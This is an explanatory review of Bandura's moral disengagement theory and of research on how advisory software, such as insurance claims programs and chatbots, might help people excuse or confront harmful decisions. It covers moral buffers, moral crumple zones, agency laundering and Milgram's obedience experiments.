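# Moral disengagement and how advisory systems might reduce or increase it

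## What moral disengagement is

Moral disengagement is the set of mental processes by which people avoid condemning themselves for conduct that breaks their own standards. Albert Bandura (1925–2021), a psychologist at Stanford University, developed the idea to explain how people with ordinary moral views can take part in fraud, cruelty or killing while keeping those views and thinking well of themselves. Researchers have since applied it to subjects including aggression among schoolchildren, corporate misconduct and the death penalty.

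A newer application is to software that gives advice. Judges, doctors and claims handlers make decisions with the help of a score or recommendation, and people describe their private quarrels to chatbots and ask who was right. Such advice might give people an excuse ("the system recommended it"). It might also make them notice harm they would rather ignore. To study which of these happens, we first need Bandura's account of how people excuse themselves.

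### Where the theory came from

Bandura's 1973 book on aggression listed most of the self-excusing habits that later made up the theory. Some resemble the excuses that the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza had described among young offenders in 1957. Bandura gave the theory its lasting form in his 1986 book *Social Foundations of Thought and Action*, and a 1990 chapter applied it to terrorism. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) revised and extended both works. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) is the text of a lecture in honour of Lawrence Kohlberg, the psychologist best known for studying how people reason about moral dilemmas. The subject was a pointed choice, because Bandura's complaint was that psychologists had hardly studied moral conduct despite their extensive work on moral reasoning.

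Bandura (2015), *Moral Disengagement*, is the fullest statement of the theory. The book, which came out in the last days of 2015 with a 2016 copyright date, applies the theory to gun manufacturers, tobacco companies, banks, the entertainment industry, terrorism, executions and climate change denial.

### How people regulate their own conduct

Bandura starts from the idea that people learn standards of right and wrong from direct teaching, from how others react to what they do, and from the standards they see others apply to themselves. Having standards is not enough to control behavior, and *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes three operations that are also needed.

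The person first monitors their own conduct, including its causes and effects (Bandura, 1991, *Social Cognitive Theory of Self-Regulation*). They then judge the conduct against their standards, taking the circumstances into account. Finally, they react to themselves and may feel satisfaction or self-reproach. People learn to expect this reaction, so the prospect of guilt discourages them from violating their standards, and the prospect of self-respect helps them follow those standards when doing so is harder.

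Bandura called these reactions self-sanctions, and his theory is mostly about the negative ones. He divided those into three forms in his reply to a critical review of the book, Dahl and Waltzer's *Moral disengagement as psychological construct* (2018). The cognitive form is self-contempt, the affective form is guilt, and the behavioural form is treating oneself harshly, such as by going without pleasures.

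Suppose, for example, that an insurance company employee has to decide on a claim for a kitchen ruined by a burst pipe. The employee has read the policy, seen the photographs, and believes the claim is valid. They also believe that a company should pay what it owes. But their team earns a bonus for keeping payouts low. If self-regulation works, the employee notices that they are about to refuse money the policyholder is owed, judges this to be wrong, anticipates how they would feel afterward, and approves the claim.

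Nothing guarantees this sequence. Self-sanctions operate only when the person's own description of what they are doing activates them. Bandura and colleagues reject the idea that conscience or the superego is a set of "perpetual internal overseers". If the employee's monitoring stops at "file 40 of 60", or if the judgement starts from a description in which nobody is cheating anybody, no self-reproach follows, even though the employee would still affirm the standard if asked. This is why, on Bandura's account, an army can turn civilians into soldiers by changing how they see the killing, without altering their personalities or moral standards.

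To reproach themselves fully, people must believe that an act was wrong, that they did it, that it caused harm, and that the person harmed deserved better. Losing any one of these beliefs weakens the self-reproach. Bandura placed the mechanisms of moral disengagement at four corresponding points: the conduct, the person's part in it, its effects, and the victim.

### The eight mechanisms in one example

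Three of the mechanisms change how the conduct itself looks. One of them, moral justification, presents a harmful act as serving a worthy purpose. Bandura's cases are mostly holy wars and political murders, in which the killers believe they are carrying out a duty. If the employee refuses the claim, the justification might be more ordinary, such as "Every pound we hold back keeps premiums down for thousands of families."

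Euphemistic labelling gives a harmful act a harmless name. Bandura's examples include "collateral damage" for dead civilians and "career alternative enhancement" for a dismissal. He also included sentences that leave out the agent, because they make an act look like the work of nameless forces. Insurers use the word "leakage" for paying out more than they had to, so an employee who refuses a claim can think of it as stopping leakage rather than refusing a person.

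Advantageous comparison sets the act beside something worse, as in "Other companies would have accused her of fraud." In the 1999 article, Bandura called these three the most powerful set because they can do more than remove guilt. An employee convinced by the argument about premiums may feel proud of the refusal.

Two further mechanisms blur the connection between the person and the harm. Displacement of responsibility treats someone else, usually an authority, as the one who made the decision. An employee might say, "The head of claims set the refusal target, so this is her decision." Bandura qualified this in a way that matters a good deal for office work. Subordinates who disowned all responsibility would be useless, since they would do their jobs only when told to. He therefore observed that the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no accountability for the effects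 of their actions. Such an employee may check every form twice and take pride in never missing a deadline. Superiors seldom openly take responsibility. They hint at what they want and avoid learning the details.

Diffusion of responsibility occurs when a decision is spread over so many people that none of them feels responsible for it. It can come from dividing work into small tasks, deciding in a group, or acting in a crowd. For example, an insurance clerk might say, "The surveyor wrote the report and the lawyers wrote the exclusions. I only fill in the letter."

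The third point, the effects, has one mechanism, called distortion of consequences. People ignore the harm, play it down, or dispute the evidence for it. The employee might think, "She'll have savings. She'll manage." Distance makes this easier because the employee doesn't see the effects on her in person.

The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanisation means seeing people as lacking human qualities or as having those of animals. Its wartime forms are notorious, but in an office it may be only a habit of speech, such as "Claimants are leeches." Attribution of blame means holding victims responsible for the harm done to them, as in "She should have had those pipes checked years ago." Bandura also included blaming circumstances, as in "With my targets, anyone would have refused", though this could equally count as displacement of responsibility. The mechanisms overlap in several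 places like this, and one excuse often fits two of them.

A person doesn't need all eight mechanisms to disengage morally, though people do combine them. Bandura's favourite example was Frank Terpil, an American arms dealer who sold torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. Terpil traded under the name Intercontinental Technology and spoke of meeting "consumer needs". He preferred not to know what buyers did with the goods, and he compared himself to the staff of the chemical company that made napalm.

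The change is also gradual. Bandura thought that people begin with acts that cause them some discomfort, find that the discomfort fades with repetition, and move on to worse acts. He cited a prison guard who strapped down the legs of condemned men at 126 executions. The guard said that at first he would think about it after getting home, but by the end "it was just another job". The employee might likewise begin by refusing doubtful claims and only later refuse good ones.

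### What falls outside the term

A person who sees nothing wrong in cheating policyholders has no self-reproach to switch off. That person lacks the standard, and Bandura's theory is about people who have it. In a filmed interview Bandura said that decent people commit most large-scale inhumanities and then live in peace with themselves. The 2002 lecture offers some evidence that standards are rarely what is missing: adolescents who differ widely in delinquency do not differ in their abstract moral values. The source for that is an unpublished manuscript by Delbert Elliott and a colleague, so it is thin support for a large claim. The same manuscript is Bandura's source for the finding that the adolescents differ in how easily they disengage. (Whether a questionnaire about such a general readiness captures what a person does on a given occasion is in dispute.)

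Failing to notice a moral issue is harder to separate from disengagement. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, use "ethical fading" for cases in which other concerns, such as a target or a deal, keep a person from noticing the ethical side of a choice. The person decides without considering their values and does not know that they have violated them. An employee who closes the file as a routine matter, without asking whether the company owes the money, fits this description. An employee who disengages has at least begun to feel troubled by that question, and settles it with an excuse.

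The distinction is harder to apply than to state, as Rees and colleagues' own example shows. They quote a trader on Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment fund, whose steady returns traders knew to be statistically impossible: "You'd stop yourself from wondering." Someone who has to stop themselves has already noticed something, and Bandura would probably have called this disregard of consequences. *Ethical Fading* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 2004) also lists euphemisms among the causes of fading, so the same euphemism can keep a moral question from arising or help someone dismiss one that has arisen. An observer who sees only the refused claim cannot tell which happened.

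Moral disengagement also differs from making excuses only to other people. In *Moral Disengagement*, a review of Bandura's book, Zsolnai (2016) explains that the theory recognises both social sanctions, which rest on fear of punishment by others, and self-sanctions. A letter that cites an exclusion clause may protect the employee from a complaint, but if the employee then lies awake over it, they have not disengaged. Bandura explicitly said that people justify harmful conduct *to themselves*. Yet much of the evidence in his book is public statements by tobacco executives and gun lobbyists, and Dahl and Waltzer object that people defending themselves are especially unlikely to admit doubt or regret. The objection seems right, and it applies equally to Terpil, who was talking to a film-maker.

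Dahl and Waltzer's deeper objection is that Bandura mistook moral reasoning for its absence. People often break one principle to keep another, as when they lie to save a life, and they may feel the conflict keenly. Bandura's example of moral justification was Alvin York, a conscientious objector who came to believe that God sometimes permits war and later won the Medal of Honor in the First World War. Dahl and Waltzer see no need to suppose that York disengaged morally, and point out that he later criticised America's part in the war. They argue that a researcher must decide that such a person's conduct was wrong before calling him disengaged, and that psychology has no method for deciding this.

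This is a serious problem for some of Bandura's applications, such as his claim that politicians who encourage larger families are disengaging. It matters less when the standard comes from the person's own judgement. The insurance employee believes that the claim is valid and that companies should pay valid claims, so no outsider has to rule on insurance ethics. Even then, sincere concern about other customers' premiums would not count as disengagement. One rough check is whether the employee would accept the same argument from an insurer that had refused their own valid claim.

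### Advice, delegation and constraint

An advisory system is software that recommends, scores or comments on a choice that a person still makes. For example, an insurer might install a program that reads each claim and displays "refuse" along with the probability that the claim is invalid. Advisory systems also include decision aids that rank several options and chatbots to which an employee describes a case. A chatbot may comment before the decision or afterward, when the employee is wondering whether they did the right thing.

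Delegation means handing over the act itself, to a program or to another person. The employee switches on automatic processing, perhaps with an instruction to keep payouts below last month's, and the program refuses the claim and sends the letter. The employee still decided to delegate the task and decided what to ask for, but does not carry out the refusal and may never learn which claims the program refused.

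A person under constraint has no choice to make. For example, the program has rejected a claim, and the employee's screen has no button to pay it.

Whether "the system decided" is true depends on which of these situations the employee is in. If the system constrains the employee, the statement is true. If the decision was delegated to the system, the statement is true of the last step but omits the earlier decision to delegate. If the system only advises, the statement is false, because the employee could have paid. Only in this last case does saying it displace responsibility for a decision that the employee made at that moment.

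These categories overlap in real workplaces. An employer may call a system advisory but require employees to justify every departure from it in writing, or count departures against them at the annual review. The greater the burden or penalty for disagreeing, the closer the advice comes to a constraint, and the less an appeal to the system looks like an excuse.

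## How advice could strengthen or weaken each mechanism

Suppose the insurance employee can overrule the claims program without penalty. The program recommends refusing the burst-pipe claim, which the employee believes is valid. The recommendation might still make it easier to refuse without self-reproach, through its content, its source, or the way the insurer has set up the task. These three influences need to be considered separately because one program can make such a refusal harder in one way and easier in another, for instance by recommending payment while showing the policyholder only as a number.

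### Content, source and set-up

The content of advice can supply a justification or remove one. "Firm decisions keep premiums fair for everyone" gives the employee a worthy purpose for refusing a claim, while "The policy covers burst pipes and no exclusion applies" makes that purpose harder to believe in. A colleague who said the same words might have the same effect, but software can show the same reason to every employee on every file. An employee who refuses a claim because the program points out a forged receipt has a good reason and is not morally disengaging.

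An employee who follows advice can hold its source responsible. Bandura thought that people will do things they normally reject if a legitimate authority accepts responsibility for the effects. A claims program cannot accept responsibility, so his idea applies only if the employee treats the program as an authority anyway, or reads its output as the wishes of the managers who bought it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a possible form of this deference, in which users repeatedly ask "Was I wrong?" and rank the chatbot's verdict above their own judgement.

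In *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (2021), Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan reviewed research on machines as role models, advisers, partners and delegates. They thought that machine role models and advisers probably corrupt people no more than human ones do. They worried more about partners and delegates, because these let people profit from wrongdoing and still feel good about themselves.

The set-up of the task includes what the employee can see of the policyholder and how much trouble an override causes. Bandura thought that distance from the victim makes harm easier, and he listed automation among the conditions that lead people to treat each other impersonally. He also thought that disengagement was easiest for intermediaries in a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. An employee who passes a program's recommendation to the department that prints the letters could easily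 feel like an intermediary, even though they make the decision.

If an override requires a two-page form, the employee can also blame circumstances, and would be partly right. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), people monitoring a simulated drone felt less responsible for a crash when the system let them select only one action, but cutting the options from six to two made no difference. People with one option had little real choice, so their lower sense of responsibility may have been accurate rather than an excuse.

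Screens can show operators the harm they cause. Bandura argued in a 2017 article that drone warfare encourages moral disengagement, and Lee (2017) replied in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, using interviews with 72 members of the British Reaper drone community. These crews may watch a man for weeks, see him play with his children, and keep watching after the strike while his family receive the body. According to Lee, they have regularly refused shots that might have killed civilians. One operator also told Lee that Islamic State was "the easiest enemy I will ever fight against" because of its atrocities. Lee considered this a legitimate moral comparison, but Bandura, answering in The Psychologist, classed it as dehumanisation. Whoever is right about that operator, the information that accompanies a display can make killing easier to accept even when the display shows the suffering it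 causes.

Seeing the person doesn't guarantee restraint either. Hongmin Yan studies employees who behave unethically to help their employers, and reports in UNSW's *When machines decide, who is responsible?* that such behaviour is strikingly common even among staff who deal with customers face to face. Yan expects "the AI suggested it" to become another excuse, but this is a forecast, and the research predates the rise of AI.

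### Predictions for the eight mechanisms

The table applies these ideas to the burst-pipe claim. All of its entries are predictions.

| Mechanism | How a recommendation could strengthen it | How a recommendation could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The program adds that refusals keep premiums down for families. | The program notes that premiums already allow for valid claims like this one. |
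| Euphemistic labelling | The button for refusing reads "Prevent leakage". | The button reads "Refuse to pay this customer". |
| Advantageous comparison | The screen shows that another team refuses twice as many claims. | The screen shows similar claims that the company paid. |
| Displacement of responsibility | The program displays "Decision: refuse" and asks the employee only to confirm. | The program sets out the evidence without a verdict and asks the employee to decide and sign. |
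| Diffusion of responsibility | The score joins the surveyor's report and the lawyers' exclusions as one more contribution. | The screen names the employee as the one person deciding the claim. |
| Distortion of consequences | The screen shows the money saved and nothing about the kitchen. | The screen shows the repair bill and how long the household has been unable to cook. |
| Dehumanisation | The policyholder appears as "risk 0.82". | The policyholder's own account of the flood appears first. |
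| Attribution of blame | The program flags "probable neglect" on the strength of the building's age. | The program reports that the surveyor found no sign of neglect. |

The right-hand column applies only if the information is true. A program that put a distressing photograph beside every claim, including fraudulent ones, would raise payouts without improving anyone's moral judgement. Some features could belong in both columns. For example, an explanation of the score lets the employee check whether the program has misread the policy, but it may also make the program look so competent that checking seems unnecessary.

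Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence* (2025), expect AI to activate mainly moral justification, displacement and diffusion of responsibility, disregard of consequences, and dehumanisation, though they allow that other mechanisms may operate too. For claims software, the three they leave out (euphemistic labelling, advantageous comparison and attribution of blame) look at least as likely, because the label on a button and an unsupported flag for neglect are among the easiest things for a designer to add. Their paper is a conceptual argument, and it draws on interviews with people who develop medical machine learning, not people who receive its advice.

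Bandura's account suggests that the measures in some rows should work better together. He reported that people strongly restrain themselves when they both feel personally responsible and see the other person as human. An insurer that asked for a signature but still displayed only "risk 0.82" would encourage personal responsibility without humanizing the person being assessed.

### The moral buffer

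In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) wrote about software for weapons and medicine. Her term "moral buffer" means a layer, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, that lets people distance themselves morally from their actions. She considered this related to moral disengagement but distinct from it. The buffer is part of a person's situation and can give them a way to disengage, so two people could use the same interface and only one of them disengage.

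Cummings thought that physical and emotional distance from the person harmed helps build a buffer, as does the impression that the computer is a legitimate authority. People may also treat the computer as an agent without realising it, especially when it acts on its own and gives little feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight automation. Cummings suggested that when several people share a decision, the computer becomes another member of the group, and each person can shift some responsibility to it. She thought decoration could contribute too, and criticised a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it made planning missile strikes feel more like a game.

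Cummings's main civilian example is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it for consultation. Cummings feared that if its recommendations proved accurate, overworked staff would start to follow them by default, and a doctor could then think the computer had made the decision to end life support. She does not cite a case of this happening.

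The moral buffer concerns how responsible the user feels. Cummings's wording sometimes obscures this because she switches between a person's *sense* of responsibility and their accountability, which usually means having to answer to someone else. A doctor might feel no responsibility for a decision and still have to explain it to the patient's family.

Cummings also discusses automation bias, the tendency to stop looking for contrary information once a computer has given an answer. An employee with automation bias may refuse a valid claim because they trust the program and think the claim is invalid. An employee behind a moral buffer may know the claim is valid but feel that refusing it is not their doing. Only the second employee has to disengage from a moral standard to refuse the claim, although the first may have been careless.

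### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who is blamed after an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had limited control over the system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and they were relying on a misleading reading. Press coverage still concentrated on "human error". In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic and killed 228 people after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots failed to recover from a stall. American news reports led with the pilots' confusion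 and mentioned only later that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. Elish acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes in both cases, but she objects that the coverage treated those mistakes in isolation from the design and management decisions that helped cause them.

Blame sometimes falls on the machine instead of its operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. She expects crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident. Since she chose prominent accidents, her cases show that the pattern occurs but not how common it is.

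All of these machines did more than advise. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) extends the idea to advice with the example of a medical chatbot that recommends an unsafe medicine. The nurse who was supposed to check the recommendation takes the blame for missing the error. The insurance employee could be blamed in the same way. If a regulator discovered hundreds of wrongly refused claims, the insurer might reply that a trained employee had reviewed every one.

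The moral crumple zone therefore concerns how other people assign blame. Elish states that she is writing about public perception, not legal liability, and the idea implies nothing about the operator's conscience. The regulator's report could be the same whether the employee agonised over each refusal or felt nothing. The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone can coexist when an employee feels that the program decided and the public thinks the employee did.

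### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, begin with a university department. Its chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but would rather avoid a quarrel with the people who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of colleagues who are sure to vote for abolition and then tells the losers that the committee decided. On their definition, someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

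1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. They ensure that another process, person or body plays a causal part in those decisions.
3. They present its actions as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing this, they obscure the extent of their own causal part.
5. As a result, they fail to account adequately for outcomes for which they are responsible.

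An insurer would meet the definition if its managers adjusted the claims program until it recommended refusing one claim in five, then told policyholders that an objective analysis had rejected their claims, without disclosing the target even to those who asked why. The fifth condition separates this from ordinary reliance on software. If the managers had adopted the program to make decisions more consistent, and explained openly how they had set it, they would have delegated some of the work, but this would not count as laundering.

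Rubel and colleagues apply the distinction to Uber. They see laundering in the company's forecasts of higher "surge" fares. The forecasts attract drivers to an area, the extra drivers make the higher fares less likely, and Uber then attributes the price to the market. Rubel and colleagues see no laundering in messages that remind drivers how close they are to an earnings goal, because Uber is open about using the messages to keep people driving.

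This account, like Elish's, concerns relations with other people, specifically whether those affected by a decision can obtain the real reasons for it. It can apply even to someone who feels guilty. The employee who could have paid but tells the policyholder "the system rejected it" is hiding their own part in the refusal, and may feel wretched while doing so. Another employee who said openly "I refused it" but felt no guilt, because they think all claimants are cheats, would be morally disengaged without laundering anything.

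Rubel and colleagues clear a Wisconsin trial court that consulted a risk score before sentencing Eric Loomis, because the judge gave other reasons that independently supported the sentence. They concede that the judge might have invented those reasons to fit the score. Their test is whether the court adequately explained its decision. That is a sensible demand to make of a court, but an adequate explanation cannot establish how the score affected the judge's sense of responsibility.

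Rubel and colleagues note that an organisation can launder its agency through a human reviewer as well as through a machine. An insurer that gave its employee forty seconds per file and then advertised "human review" would be using the employee as a moral crumple zone to hide its own part in the decisions.

### Why a machine might make its user feel more responsible

The moral buffer depends on users being able to treat the computer as something that makes decisions. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue that people often cannot do this. They consider a bank where an employee and an AI system process loans together and wrong some applicants, and nobody can tell which of them caused it. They predict that the employee will accept more responsibility than they would with a human partner, even though people tend to blame the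 AI in such cases because they distrust algorithms after an error and protect themselves when the cause is unclear.

Their argument starts from how people judge responsibility in general. People hold someone less responsible for an act if orders or a narrow role left that person little freedom to do otherwise. People also think of AI as working within instructions and limits that humans have set. The human partner therefore looks like the one who could have questioned or overruled the output, and responsibility shifts to that person. With two human partners, this contrast is absent. The explanation depends on perceived autonomy, not on whether people think the machine has a mind. An AI could seem clever enough to understand the moral issue and still seem too constrained to be held responsible.

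If this is right, "the system recommended it" is a poor excuse even to oneself. The employee may be able to tell themselves that the head of claims made the decision, because she could have decided otherwise, but it is harder to tell themselves that a program made it when the program could only calculate.

People may not reason as the prediction assumes. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) found that people regarded AI assistants as tools but still gave them a share of the responsibility. The prediction also depends on how much the machine does. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants held the AI more responsible for causing harm when it chose the means itself, even if a human had set the goal. It should therefore be harder to shift blame onto a program that displays a score than onto one that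 investigates the claim and drafts the refusal.

Even if the prediction holds, it applies only to displacement of responsibility and perhaps diffusion. An employee who accepts that the refusal is entirely their own decision can still believe that it protects other customers or that the policyholder will manage. Bandura observed that even a strong sense of responsibility only weakly restrains people who do not see the harm they cause.

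### What would favour each view

The moral buffer and the opposite prediction rest on different comparisons. Cummings considers how a computer affects a person who would otherwise feel that the decision was theirs. Nyilasy and colleagues compare a machine partner with a human one. Both could be right if advice from any source makes people feel less responsible, but advice from a machine has a smaller effect than advice from a colleague.

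An experiment could separate these explanations by having some employees decide alone, some with a colleague's recommendation to refuse, and some with the same recommendation from a program. If employees felt less responsible with the program than alone, that would favour the moral buffer. If they felt more responsible with the program than with the colleague, that would favour Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation, particularly if the difference shrank when employees believed the program had more freedom. If the program and the colleague had the same effect, the content of the advice or the mere presence of an adviser would be the likelier explanation. To test the set-up, the experiment could keep the recommendation fixed and change what the screen shows of the policyholder or how much work an override takes.

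To tell whether employees had disengaged, the experimenter would need to ask them how responsible they felt and also, both before and after the advice appeared, whether they thought the claim was valid. An employee whom the program had persuaded that the claim was invalid would have no reason to feel guilty about refusing it. The results would point to disengagement if employees who still thought the claim was valid refused it more often and expected to feel less guilty about doing so.

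The other two accounts need different evidence. To test for a moral crumple zone, researchers would have to vary how much control an operator really had and ask *observers* whom they blame. Blame that stayed high as control fell would support Elish's account, while blame that fell because the operator had followed advice would count against it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports a result of this kind, finding that observers punished selfish acts less when the acts followed selfish advice. Evidence of agency laundering would come mostly from documents showing who set the program's threshold, what result they expected, and what they told the people whose claims it rejected.

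## Early experiments and interviews

In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists tested whether people would hurt a stranger more readily when an authority took responsibility, when a group shared it, or when the victim seemed less than human. In the best-known experiments, participants gave electric shocks that they did not know were fake. Decades later, Bandura and two colleagues put related questions to prison staff who carried out executions.

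### The 1975 punishment experiment

In 1975, Bandura and two colleagues, Underwood and Fromson, published the experiment that most closely fits his theory. Participants acted as supervisors of a group solving problems. On ten occasions when the group did badly, the supervisors could punish it with an electric shock and choose how strong to make it.

The experimenters varied responsibility for the punishment by having some supervisors set the shock individually and others set it jointly as a team. They also gave each supervisor a description of the problem-solvers that emphasized their human qualities, likened them to animals, or was neutral.

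According to Bandura, supervisors who shared responsibility gave stronger shocks than those who bore it alone. Supervisors also gave stronger shocks to people whom the experimenters had likened to animals than to people described as fully human. Shocks rose steeply when shared responsibility was combined with a dehumanising description.

The experimenters also varied whether the group consistently improved after a shock or usually failed again. Supervisors of "human" groups kept the shocks low even when shocks worked, while supervisors of "animal" groups increased them sharply when shocks did not work. Increasing them made no sense as a way to improve performance, and Bandura thought that these supervisors took each new failure as further proof that the group deserved punishment.

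The supervisors' comments followed the same pattern. Those who were individually responsible for punishing people described as having human qualities rarely made excuses, and all of them disapproved of such punishment. Those who had jointly punished people called "animals" often justified the shocks and were reluctant to condemn them. Across the experiment, supervisors who made excuses had punished more harshly than those who disapproved.

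The theory predicts that last finding, but supervisors who had given strong shocks also had more to excuse, so their excuses may have come after the shocks. The experiment gives good evidence that shared responsibility and dehumanising descriptions make people harsher, but weaker evidence that they do so by suppressing self-reproach.

These supervisors could choose how strong a shock to give, so they had the same kind of freedom as the insurance employee, but nobody recommended a level to them. The closest thing to advice was someone else's description of the group, which they could have ignored. That description was more like the "probable neglect" flag on a claims screen than a recommendation to refuse.

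Bandura also cites an experiment on euphemism from the same year, by Edward Diener and colleagues. People attacked others much more cruelly when the attacks had a harmless-sounding name than when they were called aggression.

### Milgram's variations

The most famous evidence on displacement of responsibility comes from Stanley Milgram, who ran his obedience experiments between August 1961 and May 1962, mostly at Yale University. Members of the public answered an advertisement for a study of memory. Each became the "teacher" of a "learner", who was an actor. The teacher read out word pairs, tested the learner on them, and gave a shock for each mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used a fixed series of prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram (1963) scored obedience by the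 strongest shock a person gave before refusing to continue.

Bandura treats Milgram's obedience experiments as a test of displacement of responsibility because Milgram told participants that he took full responsibility for the consequences. In the version that *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012) calls the baseline, every participant went to at least 300 volts and 65% went to 450.

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. The rates in this table come from Macmillan's *Results for Some of Milgram's Experimental Conditions*.

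| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks, and the participant has no direct part in them | 92.5% |
| Learner protests from another room | 62.5% |
| Experiment takes place in an office building in Bridgeport, Connecticut | 47.5% |
| Learner is in the same room | 40% |
| Participant has to force the learner's hand onto a shock plate | 30% |
| Experimenter is not present | 20.5% |
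| Two other teachers refuse to continue | 10% |
| Two experimenters disagree | 0% |

Most versions had only 40 participants, and some had 20, so comparisons between individual versions are unreliable. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) therefore pooled the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to the maximum shock. Of the 740 participants, 43.6% obeyed. Participants obeyed less when the learner was closer to them, when the learner was a friend or relative, and when the experimenter was absent. They obeyed more when somebody else gave the shocks.

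Bandura selected six versions of Milgram's experiment and concluded that obedience rises with the authority's legitimacy as well as its closeness. The pooled analysis doesn't support the claim about legitimacy. Obedience was, if anything, somewhat higher when an apparent fellow participant took over the experimenter's role, though Haslam and colleagues suspect this may be a statistical artefact. Moving the experiment from Yale to Bridgeport had no reliable effect. The well-known gap between 62.5% obedience at Yale and 47.5% at Bridgeport is a difference of six people, 25 out of 40 against 19 out of 40.

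Milgram's experiments are poor support for the claim that people defer to a program because it seems authoritative. They give clearer evidence for the effect of an insistent authority in the room than for the effect of prestige.

### Why participants obeyed

Milgram thought that his participants had entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as carrying out another person's orders and did not feel fully responsible for the result. This is very close to displacement of responsibility. Afterwards, Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between themselves, the experimenter and the learner. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that participants who had refused to go on held themselves mainly responsible. Those who had obeyed to the end gave only slightly more of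 the responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves.

Even fully obedient participants had displaced only part of the responsibility, at least by the time Milgram asked them about it. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's explanation, suggest that participants may have felt less responsible while giving the shocks and blamed themselves later. Participants could also have blamed themselves less afterwards, because those who had given every shock had the most reason to look for an excuse.

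Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who pooled the data) offer a rival explanation, which they call engaged followership. They argue that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and with science, and believed they were contributing to something worthwhile. They point out that the polite early prompts usually worked, whereas the only direct order, "You have no other choice", always led to refusal. They and their colleagues also had people read descriptions of the experiments and estimate whom the participants had identified with. Obedience was higher in the versions where raters thought participants identified with the experimenter, and lower where they thought it was with the learner.

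Grzyb and Dolinski doubt this explanation. The direct order broke an earlier promise that participants could leave at any time, so people may have rebelled against that. In one of the versions with the highest obedience, expert raters thought that participants had identified more with the learner than with the experimenter. In a recent experiment, people obeyed just as often when the researchers presented the task as commercial marketing research as when they presented it as science. Participants who say afterwards that they were helping science may also be protecting their self-esteem.

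A more mundane possibility is that participants dreaded a confrontation. Milgram noticed that they were afraid of seeming rude if they stopped. An analysis that Grzyb and Dolinski cite divides the versions of his experiment by whether stopping required an open clash with the experimenter. An average of about 55% of participants went to the end in versions that required one, compared with about 11% in the others.

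These explanations differ on whether participants morally disengaged. A participant in an agentic state has displaced responsibility, and one who continues out of commitment to science has something like Bandura's moral justification. But a participant who continues out of embarrassment may not have disengaged, and may condemn what they are doing while they do it. Many participants showed severe stress, which fits this last explanation better than it fits moral disengagement. Obedience rates alone do not show how many participants fit each explanation.

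The embarrassment would mostly disappear with software, because an employee can overrule a claims program without being rude to anyone. The employee might still dread explaining the decision to the head of claims.

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, so recent replications stop at the tenth switch, 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski ran one in Poland with 80 people. Half of them first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner, which the researchers expected to make them feel responsible for his mistakes. In this group 31 of 40 went to 150 volts, compared with 36 of 40 among those who only tested him, but the difference was not statistically significant. The people who had taught him did need more prompting to continue, and that difference was significant. Grzyb and Dolinski attributed it to a feeling of responsibility, but they did not ask participants how responsible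 they felt. Participants may also have hesitated because they had got to know the learner while teaching him.

### Orders and free choice

Milgram's experimenter made clear what participants should do, pressed them to do it, and offered to take the blame. A program that gives advice may do only the first of these. Milgram's results for participants under orders therefore may not apply to people who are free to say no.

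Milgram ran three versions in which nobody directed participants to increase the shocks. Very few participants went to the maximum, as Haslam and colleagues explain in The Conversation's *Revisiting Milgram's shocking obedience experiments*. One of the three versions, called "group choice", is fairly close to bad advice, because actors posing as fellow teachers pressed for stronger shocks but participants could choose the level.

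None of these experiments tested advice that points towards something the person already wants to do. Milgram's participants gained nothing by hurting the learner, so they had no reason to want an excuse, whereas the insurance employee has a bonus at stake. A recommendation may matter much more in the employee's situation, so these experiments don't establish that harmful advice has little effect on people who can ignore it.

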